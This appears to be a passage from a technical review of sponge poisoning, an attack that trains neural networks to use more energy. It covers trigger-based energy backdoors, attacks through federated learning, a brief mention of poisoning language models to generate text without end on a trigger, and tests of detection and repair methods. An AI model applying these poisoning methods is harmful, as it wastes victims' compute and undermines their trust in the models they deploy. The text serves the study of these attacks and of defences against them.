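Sponge poisoning affects every input, so anyone who monitors average energy use might notice it. The energy backdoor of Brachemi Meftah and colleagues is meant to raise energy use only for images that contain a trigger. The trigger is a faint brightness pattern over the whole image. The training objective rewards neuron firing on triggered images, penalises it on clean ones and requires correct labels for both.

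These aims conflict because the same weights process both kinds of image. The researchers therefore split training into two phases. In the first, they label all triggered images with an extra class called "trigger", which forces the network to develop different internal responses to the two kinds. In the second, they remove the extra class, restore the true labels and continue training. The energy terms apply in both phases. Fewer than 5% of the training images carry the trigger.

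| Network and dataset | Energy ratio: clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 86.59% | 86.29% | 87.30% | 94.5%, 94.4%, 92.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 86.80% | 87.81% | 89.00% | 72.9%, 68.0%, 66.1% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR10 | 81.42% | 81.99% | 83.13% | 94.4%, 93.2%, 92.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 80.73% | 82.31% | 83.23% | 72.7%, 69.4%, 60.7% |

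The backdoor works as intended only in the first row, where energy use without the trigger is slightly below normal. Even there, the trigger raises energy use by only 0.8% over the clean model. The clean model's own ratio varies by more than four times that amount across the CIFAR10 test images, from 84.96% to 88.30%.

On Tiny ImageNet, much of the increase occurs without the trigger. For MobileNet-V2, the ratio rises by 2.5 percentage points with the trigger and by 1.6 without it. Accuracy falls by 12 points on triggered images and by more than three on ordinary ones, so a routine accuracy check could expose the model. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that these networks are too small to learn 200 classes as well as opposite energy behaviours for triggered and ordinary images. A larger network might do better, but they did not test one.

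### Can one participant in federated learning do it?

Cinà and colleagues name federated learning as a likely setting for the attack because the attack works when only a small share of samples is listed. This reasoning holds in one simple case, where twenty participants each compute a gradient on one batch of similar data, one of them includes the energy term, and the server averages the gradients. The averaged update is then about the same as in ordinary training with 5% of the samples listed.

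Practical systems usually differ from this case. Participants often train for many steps before sending an update, the server may select only some participants in each round, and participants may have different data. Nineteen honest participants could then change the weights in ways that partly undo the attack. A dishonest participant could enlarge its update to compensate, but some servers limit the size of updates or discard unusual ones. None of the original experiments included these conditions. In their comparison of attacks, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found it unclear what powers the attacker was assumed to have, and classed sponge poisoning as needing full control of training.

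More direct evidence comes from a 2025 experiment with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. In a federated system with encrypted updates and privacy protection, dishonest participants sent crafted updates that raised the power consumption of honest users' accelerators by up to 17.41% without affecting accuracy. Inference time rose by 2.31% and throughput fell by 4.75%. The privacy protection helped the attackers because it made their contributions harder to inspect. The experiment suggests that a participant can spread such an attack through updates alone. But it used a new technique for crafting the updates, so it does not show how well the original algorithm would work after updates are averaged.

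### Transformers and other architectures

The attack needs a network that normally produces many zeros. Te Lintelo and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU in their models with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. The energy ratio of the clean models moved close to 1, which left almost no energy saving for an attacker to remove.

Many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also leave little room for an energy increase. They commonly use the activation function GELU, which turns −1 into about −0.16 where ReLU would give 0. Very few activations are exactly zero, so a chip that skips only exact zeros saves little energy even on a clean model. te Lintelo and colleagues argue that the attack could still threaten transformers, because research suggests that ReLU works well in them too. A transformer with ReLU could have a low energy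 ratio when clean, and therefore more room for an increase. Nobody appears to have published a test of sponge poisoning on either kind of transformer.

The attacks on language models that Gu and colleagues describe mostly make the output longer, including those that tamper with training or weights. In one, an attacker who poisons less than 1% of the training data can make the model generate text without stopping whenever a trigger appears. In another, flipping one to four bits of the stored weights has a similar effect on any input. As with sponge sentences, the ceiling on sponge poisoning does not apply to these attacks, and they work on ordinary graphics processors.

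Spiking neural networks depend on inactive neurons to save energy even more than ReLU networks do. Their neurons send brief pulses, called spikes, and a neuron that sends no spike uses almost no energy on chips designed for these networks. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, altered the inputs to three such networks and increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while the predicted class stayed the same for at least 98% of the inputs. Applying a single fixed pattern to every input increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.09 to 1.24. They estimated energy from the published figures for energy per operation on Intel's Loihi chip rather than measuring it. They also describe earlier work in which an attacker flips bits in a spiking network's stored firing thresholds, so that its neurons fire more readily on every input. That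 attack resembles SkipSponge, but it lowers thresholds instead of raising biases.

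## Can a victim detect or repair a poisoned model?

The usual acceptance test measures accuracy, which sponge poisoning mostly preserves. Even from a low score, a customer can conclude only that training went badly. To recognise the attack, the customer has to examine the model's energy use or its activations.

### Energy limits

A customer can require the finished model to stay below a certain energy ratio, but the limit is hard to set because clean models' ratios vary widely. The six clean models that Cinà and colleagues trained had ratios from 0.627 to 0.767, and they conclude that a customer could hardly estimate the right level without training the model. The ratio can vary even for the same network and dataset, since a clean ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10 had a ratio of 0.749 in their experiments and 0.866 in the energy-backdoor experiments.

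That gap is large enough to hide an attack. With λ = 1 and 5% of the samples listed, the poisoned ResNet18 had a ratio of 0.847. A customer who took 0.866 as normal would accept this model, although it uses 13% more energy than its clean counterpart. Using 0.749 as the norm instead would lead the customer to reject the clean model from the other experiments.

An attacker who knows the limit can lower λ until the model passes. Te Lintelo and colleagues list the ability to set an energy cap as an advantage of SkipSponge, and consider this impossible with sponge poisoning. In practice, SkipSponge is only more convenient, because it can stop at the cap, whereas an attacker using sponge poisoning may have to train several models with different values of λ.

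A limit on the ratio still restricts the damage. If the clean ratio would have been 0.749 and the customer accepts nothing above 0.80, the attacker can raise this network's energy use by at most about 7% (0.80/0.749 ≈ 1.07). Without a limit, the attacker could raise it by up to 34%.

### Counting the neurons that fire

Gu and colleagues point out that screening incoming images does not help, because the images sent to a poisoned model are ordinary. Their survey also lists monitoring of activation sparsity as a defence and credits it to *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, which explains why some images make more neurons fire but does not build or test a monitor.

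The survey describes monitoring as a way to spot sponge examples, which make more neurons fire than other images do. In a poisoned model, nearly every image makes too many neurons fire, so sponge examples no longer stand out. Monitoring would therefore require knowing how many neurons fire in a clean model. Energy limits are hard to set for the same reason. In the seven clean networks of the uniform-inputs study, the average share of neurons firing after ReLU varied from 40% to 62% on ordinary photographs.

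The share of neurons that fire also depends on the image. Large areas of even colour, such as sky or water, contain few of the patterns that a convolutional layer responds to, so the layer's outputs cluster around zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these outputs, and in common networks it moves such a cluster above zero more often than below it. ReLU then lets most of the values through. In ResNet-18, 59% of neurons fired on average, but the share was 68% for the hundred natural photographs that activated the most neurons. A clean model on an underwater camera could therefore trigger a false alarm.

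Someone who has a clean model for comparison should still be able to detect strong poisoning. In VGG16 models trained on CIFAR10, te Lintelo and colleagues found that sponge poisoning raised the share of positive activations in every layer by 10% to 50%, in places to more than 99%. SkipSponge left some layers unchanged and raised the share in others by only a few percentage points. The average biases also differed more from the clean model's after sponge poisoning than after SkipSponge, but this is weaker evidence of tampering because two clean training runs can also end with different biases.

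Some of these layers might look suspicious even without a clean model to compare them with. A ReLU layer in which 99% of the neurons fire passes on its input almost unchanged. The customer already runs the test images through the model to measure accuracy, and can check for such layers in the same pass. But a smaller λ would make the layers look more normal, and none of these studies measured how often such a check would miss a poisoned model or reject a clean one.

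### Reverse training

Cinà and colleagues repaired poisoned models by continuing to train them with the sign of the energy term flipped. For a listed sample, the update becomes

w ← w − α(∇L + λ∇E)

so the program now lowers the number of firing neurons while keeping the classification loss low. The repair has one advantage over the attack. The attack cannot act directly on a neuron that outputs zero, but the repair can act on any neuron that fires, provided its activation is not so large that the energy term's curve is flat.

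They applied this repair to the six listed models that were poisoned with the stronger settings and 15% of samples. The table compares the results with the clean models. The fourth column shows how much of the increase in the energy ratio the repair removed. A figure above 100% means the repaired model uses less energy than the clean one.

| Task and network | Energy ratio, clean | Poisoned → repaired | Increase removed | Accuracy, clean → poisoned → repaired |
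|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 0.749 | 0.922 → 0.770 | 88% | 92.3% → 90.9% → 90.4% |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.894 → 0.713 | 88% | 88.0% → 87.9% → 85.5% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 0.767 | 0.967 → 0.858 | 55% | 94.7% → 92.9% → 92.7% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 0.708 | 0.956 → 0.912 | 18% | 93.3% → 93.2% → 90.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 0.673 | 0.978 → 0.564 | 136% | 76.2% → 78.1% → 78.0% |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 0.627 | 0.984 → 0.555 | 120% | 77.1% → 79.7% → 78.7% |

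The repair worked best on CelebA, where the repaired VGG16 used 11% less energy than the clean model and was more accurate. It could do more than undo the attack because nobody had trained the clean model to save energy. The same term could probably make many unpoisoned models more efficient. On GTSRB, the repaired VGG16 still used 29% more energy than the clean model and had lost three points of accuracy.

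The choice of σ may explain part of this difference. The attack on the GTSRB VGG16 used σ = 0.0001, which rewards raising activations to about 0.1, where each counts as 0.99 of a firing neuron. The repair used σ = 0.000001. At an activation of 0.1, the slope of its energy term is only about 0.002, which hardly pushes the activation down. With σ = 0.001, the value used to repair both ResNet18 models on CIFAR10 and GTSRB, the slope would be about 1.7. On CelebA, the attack and the repair both used σ = 0.000001, so their energy terms were steep over the same range of activations.

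Larger values of σ or λ would presumably reduce accuracy too much on GTSRB, since Cinà and colleagues chose the settings that combined low energy use with high accuracy. They found that high values of λ produced models that used less energy than normally trained ones but classified too poorly to be useful. Setting σ or λ too high can also leave neurons that output zero for every image. ReLU then blocks their gradient, so later training may not reactivate them.

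### Does repair cost as much as retraining?

Cinà and colleagues conclude that a victim should throw a poisoned model away, because repairing it takes as much computation as training a new one. This was true in their experiments, where the original training and the repair each took 100 passes through the data. The repair also selected 5% of the samples for extra processing, which adds about 5% to the computation. A customer who outsourced training for lack of hardware would also lack the hardware for the repair.

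A repair may need fewer than 100 passes. Cinà and colleagues report that after a few passes a model still uses more energy or is less accurate than a clean one, but they do not say how many passes would be enough. Their step size started at 0.025 and shrank by 5% at a time. If it shrank once per pass, the first 30 passes account for almost four-fifths of the sum of the step sizes, and the last 50 for about 7%. Most of the energy reduction may therefore come early, although the small late steps could matter for accuracy.

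If a repair needs the full 100 passes, training a new model is usually the better choice because it gives the customer a model the attacker never touched. On GTSRB, the new model would also use less energy and be more accurate than the repaired one.

### Noise, clipping and fine-pruning

Te Lintelo and colleagues tested several repairs that need less computation against both sponge poisoning and SkipSponge. Two of them change the weights without retraining. The first adds random noise to the convolutional weights, in the hope that the noise disrupts the attacker's changes more than it harms the network's accuracy. The second clips the weights to a narrower range, in case the attack has left unusually large values. The defender adds more noise or narrows the range further until accuracy has fallen by 5%.

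Neither adding random noise to the weights nor clipping them had much effect on image classifiers. The weights influence the number of zeros only indirectly, and random noise can raise a neuron's sum as easily as lower it. The researchers then adapted both defences to the biases that SkipSponge changes. The adapted noise is always negative, and the adapted clipping lowers only large positive biases.

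They also adapted fine-pruning, a defence against backdoors that sets some parameters to zero and retrains the model briefly. Fine-pruning normally targets the last convolutional layer, but the extra energy use arises in earlier layers. They therefore set positive biases to zero in all layers that feed a ReLU, then retrained the model for 5% of the original number of passes.

The table shows the increase in simulated energy over a clean model, in per cent, before and after each defence.

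| Network, dataset and attack | Before | Noise on weights | Noise on biases | Clipped biases | Fine-pruned biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR10, SkipSponge | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10, sponge poisoning | 32.6 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10, SkipSponge | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10, sponge poisoning | 22.6 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
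| ResNet-18, GTSRB, SkipSponge | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.3 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB, sponge poisoning | 13.6 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 12.5 |

The adapted defences often reduced the effect of SkipSponge but barely affected sponge poisoning in colour-image classifiers. Sponge poisoning trains all the weights to keep neurons firing, so lowering some biases removes only a small part of the cause. However, clipping the biases of VGG16 trained on MNIST's handwritten digits cut the energy increase from 8.9% to 0.1%.

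Fine-pruning raised the accuracy of some poisoned models and lowered that of others. A ResNet-18 attacked with SkipSponge recovered from 87% to 91% on CIFAR10, close to the clean model's 92%. A sponge-poisoned VGG16 fell from 74% to 51% on GTSRB and still used 25.8% more energy than the clean model. On CIFAR10, the sponge-poisoned VGG16 fell to 75% from either 86% or 89%, since te Lintelo and colleagues give different starting accuracies in two tables. Because pruning stops once accuracy has dropped by 5%, much of this damage probably happened during the brief retraining.

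Image generators were also difficult to repair. For the StarGAN that changes the apparent age of faces, fine-pruning cut SkipSponge's energy increase from 4.8% to 1.3%, but it also reduced the similarity between the poisoned model's pictures and the clean model's from 95% to 84%. For the StarGAN that turns hair black, similarity fell to 80%, a level at which pictures are visibly blurred and their backgrounds oversaturated.

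The last defence tested was brief retraining with a stronger penalty on large weights. This could reduce or even eliminate the extra energy use, but accuracy fell whenever it did. The penalty applies to every weight in the network, and the retraining, at 5% of the length of the original training, was too short for the model to recover.

These tests favour the defender in one respect, because the adapted defences assume a defender who knows how SkipSponge works, while the attacker does not prepare for the defence. Gu and colleagues found no defence in their survey that had been tested against a latency attacker who adapts to it.

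Another possible defence is to have the chip treat very small activations as zero. This might work against sponge poisoning, because the energy term gives almost no reward for raising an activation far above zero. Gu and colleagues report that Krithivasan and colleagues' input attack withstands such thresholding, but none of the repair studies discussed here tried it on a poisoned model. The threshold would also remove small activations that the network needs, which would reduce accuracy by an unknown amount.

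### Pruning models for wearable sensors

Developers often prune models for small devices to save memory and energy. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* tests whether this pruning also counters sponge poisoning. Its experiments used small networks trained to recognise activities from phone motion sensors, on two public datasets, UCI HAR and MotionSense. The sponge objective was applied to none, 10% or all of the training samples, with λ = 1 and σ = 0.00001.

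Accuracy dropped significantly on both datasets when the researchers listed 10% of the samples, but recovered as they listed more. An accuracy check might therefore catch the 10% version. In the original image experiments, however, listing 5% or 15% of the samples made little difference to accuracy. The researchers report that energy use and prediction time rose with the share of listed samples.

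They then pruned between 10% and 50% of each model, either by setting individual weights to zero or by removing whole neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons significantly lowered energy use and delay at similar accuracy, while heavier pruning reduced accuracy. But pruning also lowered the energy use of the clean models. To show that pruning repairs poisoning, a study would have to find that it cuts the energy use of poisoned models by a larger percentage than that of clean ones. If it cuts both by a fifth, the poisoned model still uses the same percentage more energy than the clean one.

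The measurements are too weak to settle this. They came from a desktop computer rather than a wearable device, and some were too small for the software, CodeCarbon, to register. The researchers call the differences in energy consumption marginal when explaining why the clean model's starting value shifted between runs.

The results are harder to interpret because standard GPU software multiplies by zeros anyway, so neither the extra firing neurons nor the zeroed weights should have changed energy use much. Yet zeroing weights reduced delay more than removing neurons did, even though only removing neurons can shrink the matrices being multiplied. Variation between runs could account for much of this.

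Gu and colleagues say the study cut the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times, but neither number appears in the study's text. On a zero-skipping chip, a fourfold increase would require the clean model to have an energy ratio of 0.25 or less, far below that of any clean image classifier in the original experiments.
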